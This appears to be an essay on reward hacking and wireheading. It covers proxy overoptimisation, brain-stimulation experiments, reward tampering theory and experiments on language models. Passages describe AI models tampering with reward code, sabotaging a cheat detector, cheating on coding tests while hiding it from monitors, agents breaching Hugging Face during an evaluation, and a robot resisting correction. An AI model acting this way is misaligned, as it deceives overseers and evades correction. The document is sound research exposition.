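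An error can also do harm without being extreme if it depends on the target. Kwa and colleagues give an example that resembles a teacher who recognises excellent and terrible essays at sight but guesses at the middling ones. Only options with $U$ between −1 and 1 have any error, which averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 2. At every level of the target, then, the score is right on average. Options that score above 1 have an average target value of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 have an average of only about 0.32, because nearly all of them are middling options with lucky errors. (At still higher scores, the average slowly rises towards 1, the top of the middling range. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, which seems to be a slip.)

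### Leaving something out

The boat's score had no random error, but it left out whether the boat finished the race. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the agent's reward counts only some of them, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for the first two. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The table follows one possible path from an invented starting point.

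| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers are right to be pleased, because the system is moving attention from things they have plenty of to things they lack. After the midpoint, each further unit of revenue or engagement takes away more than a unit of the rest. Someone who compared the proxy with the true total only during the first half would have found perfect agreement.

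Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could give up a little more of it to gain something its reward counts. In the table the omitted attributes cannot fall below 0, which limits the damage. The total can fall below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually produce this second condition.

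The assumption that everything competes for the same resources matters. If the targets in CoastRunners had reappeared only after a boat crossed the finish line, leaving the finish out of the reward would probably have done little harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, but this is hard when nobody has listed them. Or people can regularly revise the reward to include whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

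### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

It would be better to find a proxy that could never mislead an agent. Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition of what such a proxy would have to avoid. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

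$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, an agent could switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, gain proxy reward and lose true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan it ranks above another includes at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen.

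But suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Cleaning it half the time scores 0.5 on both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's measure. The coin toss scores higher on the proxy than a plan the owner prefers, so the proxy is hackable after all.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. Expected reward is an average, so mixing a good policy with a bad one can produce any value in between. Unless the proxy and the true reward space the policies in the same proportions, they will rank some mixture and a third policy in opposite orders. For a finite list of policies, though, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. We can find one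 by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies tie.

This result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that maximising a proxy will end in disaster. A proxy counts as hackable however small the loss is and however unlikely training is to lead to it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing proxy, which is hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover that policy. They conclude that we have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or else do without reward maximisation.

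### Overoptimising a reward model

To decide how much optimisation is too much, we need to know where the true score peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They used this "gold-standard" model to pick the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded how the gold-standard score changed.

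They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

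Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it fades, and each method has its own values. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at $d=5, but reaching that distance would require about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move much farther from the starting policy, so it can go well past the peak.

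Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the results were known. Larger proxy models and more data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

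Kwa and colleagues also point out that independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, since the target would then keep rising. They suspect that the errors depend on the target, because answers that exploit a flaw in the proxy tend to have features people dislike. The experiment also can't detect flaws that the gold model shares with the proxies, because the gold model is only a stand-in for people.

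These models are now several generations old, but the pattern has lasted. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less, and evaluators that reason better are not necessarily more robust.

The evidence on whether larger models overoptimise less is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later experiment in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. That experiment used methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper also cites work in which more capable agents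 often exploited badly specified rewards and ended up with less true reward than weaker agents. A larger model may learn people's preferences more accurately, but this doesn't help if the reward leaves out something they care about.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far we should optimise for a given amount of data. If true rewards vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that a divergence of $K$ can't improve the average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set another limit. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, so it gives us no reason to prefer any answer outside that group, and the best of $2M$ random answers is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

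$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Once $K$ is about as large as $\log M$, further optimisation can get no more information from the data. More data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the possible gain by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It describes what a good procedure can achieve, so performance levels off and doesn't fall, though a careless procedure can do worse. They also discuss a theoretical model from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), in which an agent that searches a large enough set of outcomes for the highest proxy value is very likely to cause a catastrophe.

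### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think Skalse and colleagues' definition excludes almost every realistic proxy. On their account, a designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a measure that goes with success under that behaviour. So they define a proxy as a reward whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns.

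In one traffic simulation, the true aim is to shorten everyone's journey and the proxy is average speed. The two are closely related under ordinary human driving. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, keeping the average speed high, while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block a slip road indefinitely, so the correlation seen in ordinary driving gave little evidence of whether the proxy would still track journey times when cars did.

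Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty from the definition. Let $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_U$ be the gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations. They prove that

$$\Delta_U\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. Suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy has improved by 2 standard deviations. If $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 2.5, the true reward has improved by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 5, the formula allows a loss of up to 1.25. Training an agent to maximise the proxy minus the square-root term therefore encourages it to stay where the proxy is still informative.

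The usual KL penalty compares what the policies do in each situation, whereas this one also compares the situations they reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost the same as the reference policy, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The $\chi^2$ measure also penalises rare events much more heavily. If a policy spends 1% of its time in a situation that the reference policy reaches once in a million steps, this adds about 100 to $\chi^2$ but only about 0.09 to the KL divergence.

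The median true rewards in four of their tasks were as follows (higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands):

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
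| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. For traffic and insulin, it also achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic task it achieved only about a tenth, presumably because the best policy was very different from the reference policy. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour discourages good new ideas as well as bad ones. For the chatbot, the usual KL penalty did almost as well, at 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the chatbot on its "true" reward, a larger reward model, because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

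The method has drawbacks. The designer has to train a second network to estimate how far the agent has moved from the reference policy. The proof doesn't guarantee any improvement, only that when the formula predicts a gain, the result won't be a loss. The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to guess the strength, though the researchers' method worked over a fairly wide range.

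The definition also depends on the choice of reference policy, since a poor one makes hacking easy to avoid. Still, the definition gives designers a standard they can meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and proves that proxies corrected by its method aren't hackable in this sense.

### Evolved pleasure and written rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition fits evolved pleasure well if we take our ancestors' way of life as the reference policy. Among the foods they could find, sweeter ones tended to have more energy, but supermarkets sell foods outside that range. Omission is also a problem here, because the pleasure of a salty meal doesn't reflect the slow harm the salt does.

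The pleasantness of food and drink changes with the body's needs, somewhat like the regular revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. Many bodily pleasures therefore fade as we pursue them. Someone who tried to maximise the pleasure of eating would be full within an hour, whereas the boat's reward for each lap of the lagoon stayed the same however many laps it had done.

The comparison between tastes and designed rewards is weaker because they came about differently. Natural selection tested tastes over whole lives and many generations, and eliminated most of those that were ruinous in the conditions of the time. A designer can write a reward in an afternoon and give it to an agent that searches much harder for ways to maximise it than any person would. The points in CoastRunners had presumably worked well enough for human players, who wanted to race. A person eats about a thousand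 meals a year and can't try every possible diet, whereas Gao and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers. But a food company that tests hundreds of recipes and sells the one people like best does some of this searching for its customers.

A designer can also correct a reward in an afternoon, while natural selection would need many generations to adjust our taste for sugar. This helps only if someone notices the problem, and the proxy may keep rising after the true score has started to fall.

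The two cases also differ in whether anyone is let down when the signal no longer tracks its target. Natural selection has no purposes, so a couple who use contraception aren't failing anyone. But the researchers who trained the boat wanted it to finish the race, so they didn't get what they wanted when it failed to finish.

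## What happens when a learner can act on its own reward signal?

The boat in CoastRunners exploited its score, but it couldn't change how the game counted points. Some learners can produce their reward signal directly, without the events their designers meant it to record. Computer scientists call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals sent current through a wire into their own brains.

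### Rats at the lever

The American psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes how he gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered around an open enclosure, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever, and *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) reports that some pressed it hundreds of times an hour.

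"Positive reinforcement" means only that the animals did more of whatever had produced the current. But Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the paper with bringing pleasure into the brain, and many people have read it as a finding about pleasure.

Later experimenters made rats choose between the current and things they needed. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, put 16 thirsty rats in a box with two levers, one for water and one for brain stimulation. The rats had half an hour a day in the box and no water outside it. Over four days, eight of them almost entirely neglected the water. When Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with the rats hungry and food in place of water, the same eight neglected the food.

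Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current made the rats feel full or quenched their thirst. They recorded when each rat stimulated itself, and later played the same pattern of current back to it while only the lever for food or water worked. The rats pressed that lever about as much as usual, so the current hadn't removed the need for food or water. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the rats received a reward without any reduction in drive.

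Rossi and Stutz concluded that the current was simply a stronger reinforcer than food or water. All eight rats that deprived themselves had electrodes in one bundle of nerve fibres or in a region where its fibres converge, and none of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. These eight rats had also pressed faster for the current than the others did before they had to choose. These results don't show that the current felt better than a drink.

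### Electrodes in people

People can describe what electrical stimulation of the brain feels like. Around 1970 the New Orleans psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brain of a young man known as patient B-19, partly to try to stop him being attracted to men. BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment "shabby and shameful". According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 stimulated himself about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

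Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, doubt that B-19's electrodes produced much pleasure. They point out that the current aroused him sexually and made him want to press again, but the reports contain no clear description of an intensely pleasant sensation. His protest at losing the stimulation doesn't show that he enjoyed it, because he would also have protested at losing something he only badly wanted.

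An earlier paper by Heath, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, gives another reason for doubt. It describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient pressed most often for a current that made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He kept pressing to bring the memory into focus, but never quite recalled it.

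*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes a woman of 48 with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The current caused erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged for help in limiting her access to it, but soon demanded it back.

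The erotic sensations may well have been pleasant, but she also had attacks of anxiety, and at times she clearly judged that she would be better off without the stimulator. Her behavior is therefore poorly described as choosing the greatest pleasure available.

### Wanting what hurts

Sizer's argument that pleasure has two facets used Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting a reward and liking it. That distinction began with rats that still liked food they no longer sought, and Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain still licked their lips at a sweet taste. They could also still learn to dislike it, and gaped in disgust after researchers paired the taste with sickness.

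When researchers instead stimulated dopamine systems, rats pursued and ate more food without showing more liking for it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that produces surges of dopamine, doesn't raise people's ratings of pleasure either. The rats' facial expressions are only a proxy for how food feels to them, but people's own ratings give the finding some support.

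If a rod gives painful shocks, normal rats touch it once or twice and then avoid it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated rats' amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever the rats encountered such a rod. These rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation doesn't make shocks pleasant. When researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, the rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. Pairing it with cocaine reversed the preference.

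So an animal can work hard for something that gives it no pleasure. Counting lever presses shows how strongly the animal pursues the current, but not how the current feels. The rats that starved for stimulation may have enjoyed it intensely, a little or hardly at all.

### Addiction

Many researchers used to think that people with addictions first take a drug for pleasure and later keep taking it to avoid the misery of withdrawal. This explains some drug use, but people also become addicted to cocaine, which causes fairly weak withdrawal, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

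Robinson and Berridge proposed a different explanation in 1993. In vulnerable people, repeated use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and to things associated with it. This change can last for years, and it increases wanting but not liking. A former user who sees a familiar street corner may therefore feel a sudden urge to take the drug, even if she isn't in withdrawal and doesn't expect to enjoy it much.

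A ten-year study of drinkers supports this. Those who developed a disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Side effects of Parkinson's treatment are perhaps better evidence, because the treatment changes the dopamine system directly. Up to 45% of patients on medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. Some patients take far more L-DOPA than their doctors prescribed and visit several neurologists to get it, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

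Other researchers disagree about how much wanting explains. Some still see withdrawal and distress as the main causes of addiction, and think that dopamine function declines in addicted people. Others think drug use becomes a habit, as when a smoker lights a cigarette after every meal without noticing. Robinson and Berridge accept that distress and weakened self-control contribute. They reject the habit theory because addicted people have to find money and a seller and make a deal, often in new circumstances every day. This is good evidence against a fixed routine, although the final act of taking the drug might still be habitual. Their own theory applies only to a minority of users, since most people who try even heroin don't become addicted to it.

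### An agent with a delusion box

The animals and patients had to discover by experience what the current did. A theorist can instead ask what a perfectly rational agent would do if it understood its own reward signal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an agent with unlimited computing power and a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world. If the world would have produced observation $o_e$, the agent receives

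$$o=d(o_e)$$

where $d$ is any function the agent chooses. The observation includes the reward, so the agent can set the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.

Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.6 per step, the box gives 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Working on the task forever gives a total discounted reward of $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. If setting up the box takes one step with no reward, using it forever after that gives $0.9\times 1/(1-0.9)=9$. An agent that maximises future reward therefore uses the box, no matter how badly the task then goes. The agent resembles someone who plugs into Nozick's experience machine, except that it has lost nothing by its own standard, which is reward.

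Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would use the box as well. One seeks certain observations instead of a reward, and the box can supply them. The other tries to predict its observations correctly, which is easy if the box keeps them from changing. A fourth agent, which seeks knowledge of its environment, would gain little from the box because it learns nothing from observations that it made up. Replacing the reward with a goal therefore doesn't remove the incentive to use the box if the goal concerns what the agent observes.

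### Judging the future by the present goal

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues analysed such cases with causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An arrow in a diagram means that one thing influences another. The agent may have a reason to interfere with something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to whatever it is maximising. For an ordinary reward maximiser there are two worrying paths:

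$$\text{action}\to\text{reward function}\to\text{reward}$$
$$\text{action}\to\text{input to the reward function}\to\text{reward}$$

An agent can rewrite the rule that turns events into reward. It can also leave the rule alone but give it false information, as Ring and Orseau's agent does.

Whether a learner tampers with its reward function can depend on which function it uses to judge the future. Suppose a robot can move 3 diamonds a day for ten days, with a reward of 1 for each. It can instead spend the first day rewriting its reward function so that it receives 100 a day regardless of what it does. If it maximises the reward it will actually receive, it compares 30 with the 900 it would get over the remaining nine days, and rewrites the function. If it judges the future by its *present* function, it predicts that it would have no reason to move diamonds after the change, so it compares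 30 with 0 and leaves the function alone.

This removes the reason to tamper but gives the robot a reason to resist correction. Suppose the engineers plan to switch it to moving rocks after five days. That future is worth only 15 under the robot's present function. If the robot could prevent the switch by spending one day locking the engineers out, it would move 27 diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues consider a further change, in which the robot plans as if it would go on moving diamonds whatever happened to its reward function. It then expects 30 if it leaves the engineers alone and 27 if it spends a day locking them out, so it lets them make the switch. But it is planning for a future it won't have, so it might spend the first five days building a cart for diamonds and have to abandon it on the sixth.

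Neither version solves the problem of false inputs. If the present function counts diamonds in the camera image, the robot still does well by taping a photograph of diamonds over the lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. The photograph then doesn't help, because the robot knows it taped the photograph there. This method works only to the extent that the robot's beliefs are accurate.

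These arguments concern agents that explicitly calculate a total and choose the action that makes it largest. Training a neural network with rewards may not produce such an agent.

### Does training by reward produce a desire for reward?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes two easily confused claims. Inferential hedonism, his name for ordinary psychological hedonism, holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and want other things only because they believe these will bring them pleasure or spare them pain. Reinforcement hedonism holds that people can ultimately desire anything, including someone else's good, but that a desire persists only if satisfying or imagining it brings pleasure. On this view, a mother may want her son to recover for his own sake, even if the desire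 would have faded had caring for him never pleased her.

Garson rejects the first claim and defends the second. One of his arguments against the first comes from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. A parent who wanted only pleasure would stop looking after a child if they came to believe that doing so brought them none, so natural selection would probably favour parents who simply want the child to do well. Stephen Stich replied that selection could have made parents' belief that caring for a child brings pleasure unshakeable. Garson thinks this would reduce the hedonist's disadvantage but not remove it, because the hedonist's mind still has one more part that can fail.

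An experiment by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson illustrates the second claim. A rat drank sugar water and became sick hours later. It still pursued sugar water until it tasted it again and felt nauseous. The nausea changed what the rat wanted, but the rat had apparently been pursuing sugar water rather than a feeling.

Garson admits that reinforcement hedonism would have a problem if a single brain process caused both pleasure and reinforcement, and pleasure itself reinforced nothing. The rats that sought the shock rod are also a problem for it, because something other than pleasure seems to have reinforced their pursuit of the rod. The distinction between pleasure and reinforcement also applies to machines if we replace pleasure with reward.

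The AI researcher Alex Turner defended the machine version of the second claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a simple form of the training he discusses, a network with parameters $\theta$ takes an action $a$ in situation $s$ and gets reward $r$. The training program then changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the reward is positive, the network becomes more likely to take that action in that situation. The reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and nothing in the formula requires that computation to be about reward.

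In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would. The robot knows that pressing the button would train it to do so more often, but none of the tendencies it has acquired would lead it to seek that result.

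It also matters whether the robot ever presses the button during training. If it has a one in a million chance of doing so in each of 10,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that it never will. If it never does, the reward for pressing the button has no effect on the network, however large that reward is. Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't need to try the box, because it calculates how much reward the box would give.

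Turner doesn't claim that a trained network could never want reward, and his critics argue that a capable one probably would. Ajeya Cotra's argument, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), starts from the mistakes that human raters make. If they misjudge 5 answers in every 100, a model that always does what they really want gets 95 good ratings, while one that predicts how they will rate each answer can get all 100. Training therefore favours the second model whenever the two differ. Turner's defender can reply that training has to start from the network's existing motives, and that a model that has become good at helping may seldom try anything else. This is reasonable if the mistakes are rare, but a long training run gives the model many chances to discover them.

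In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward depends on the number on the box, and that it depends on the number the camera sees. A curious agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. It would find that the second hypothesis is right, and would then have a reason to keep the paper there. This argument assumes that the agent is already trying to find out what produces reward so that it can get more, and Turner doubts that training will produce such an agent.

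### Evidence from language models

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, though it had never had a chance to do so in training. A model without the earlier training never did in 100,000 trials. So learning to game other tasks can make a model more likely to tamper with its reward. But the rate was only about 0.14%, and an agent that wanted reward above all and wasn't afraid of discovery would presumably have tampered nearly every time.

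A year later, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other settings, mostly in ways that had never earned it any reward. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and hid its intentions. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

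They then repeated the training with an instruction that said cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour elsewhere mostly disappeared. The model learned different things from being rewarded for the same kind of cheating, which fits Turner's account well. If training simply produced a desire for reward, the instruction should have made little difference. But the result doesn't rule out such a desire, and we would expect a model that hoped to go on cheating to sabotage the detector. We also can't infer much about how often a model would think of these ways to cheat unaided, because the researchers supplied them.

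Developers' own reports describe both kinds of behaviour. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a test that removed the images from questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This looks like a habit of answering that had been rewarded in training, since a model aiming for a high score would have little reason to expect one here. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The models sometimes cheated, but much less often when the prompt told them not to. A fixed habit wouldn't respond to the prompt so readily. A model that pursued reward might respond if it took the prompt as a clue to how its work would be graded, but so might a model that simply follows instructions.

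The largest incident so far is also hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

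The agents coordinated with one another in an unusual situation, so a fixed routine explains their behavior no better than it explains how people find a new way to buy drugs. They had begun to make plans about how their work was graded. But an agent might study a scorer because it wants a high score, because it wants to do the task and isn't sure what counts as success, or because working out how graders behave led to higher reward in training. The agents didn't steal the answers, which would have been a more direct way to get a high score. This is some evidence against the first explanation, though they might have avoided stealing because they feared detection. An evaluation score also isn't a reward in the technical sense unless someone uses it to train the agent.

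### Telling a desire from a habit

To find out what an agent wants, we have to separate things that went together in training. Dickinson's experiment with the sugar water shows one way to do this, which is to make an outcome worthless and see whether the animal still works for it. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by telling it convincingly, before a task, that the grading has changed. A model that wants reward should change its behaviour at once, while one acting out of habit should carry on until new training changes it.

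A change of behaviour wouldn't be enough on its own, because a model that merely follows instructions might also respond to the announcement. The test has to set what the grader rewards against what the user wants:

| Situation | Wants reward | Wants what the user wants | Has a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants a full answer, but the grader rewards short ones | Answers briefly | Answers fully | Answers as it did in training |
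| Nobody will grade the answer | Has no reason to make an effort | Makes the same effort | Makes the same effort |
| It discovers an unfamiliar way to set its own reward | Uses it | Leaves it alone | Probably ignores it |

A real model might have some of each motive, and different motives might guide its behavior in different tasks. Researchers would also have to distinguish seeking reward from seeking things that usually come with it, such as passing the tests or pleasing a rater, by rewarding one of these and not the others.

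Persistence is harder to interpret than the table suggests. Robinson and Berridge object that psychologists too readily call behaviour a habit if it continues after the outcome has lost its value, because a compulsive desire could also sustain it. The rat at the shock rod got nothing good from touching it, yet climbed a barrier to reach it. Blocking the usual route helps separate the two explanations, since finding a new route suggests desire rather than habit.

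Asking an agent about its motives is not a reliable way to learn them. The cocaine users who chose a tiny dose over saline sincerely denied that they were choosing it, and training may have rewarded a language model for describing its motives in a particular way. A model's written reasoning is better evidence when nobody has trained it to look good. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat on coding tests. After they penalised it heavily for writing about these plans, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

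A model that optimizes for long-run reward may also treat the situation as a possible test. If it predicts that researchers will retrain any model that sets its own reward, it will leave the reward alone, just as a model that aims at what the user wants would. The test can distinguish the two only if the reward-seeking model predicts that nobody will find out if it sets its own reward.

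## Can a machine learn what is good for people from what pleases them?

Even a machine that didn't tamper with its reward signal and aimed only at people's good would have to learn what is good for them. Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want, or what is good for them, from their choices, ratings or other reactions. The machine has to rely on these reactions because nobody can measure well-being directly, and each step from a person's good to the machine's reward can lose information about that good.

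Suppose Daniel has sent his sister an unfair, angry message and asks an AI assistant whether he was right. An honest answer would help him make up with her, but a flattering one is more pleasant to read, so what pleases him differs from what is good for him. (A hedonist would say it differs only from what is good for him later, since the pleasure is itself good for him.) His rating can also differ from how he feels about the answer. He may press the thumbs-up button because the answer came quickly, or feel grateful for an honest answer only the next day, when nobody asks him to rate it.

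Developers train a reward model on the ratings of many people like Daniel. The model has to predict ratings for answers that nobody has rated, and it may give high scores to a confident tone just because good answers in the training data happened to have one. Fixing one step doesn't fix the others. Even if the model predicted exactly when Daniel would press the button, he might still press it for the flattering answer.

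### Hibbard's machines and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

In an early proposal, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to value those.

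He himself warned against maximising average happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 2, 8 and 8, their average is 6, and a machine could raise it to 8 by letting the first person die. He instead took a mother's love for her children as his model, because she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

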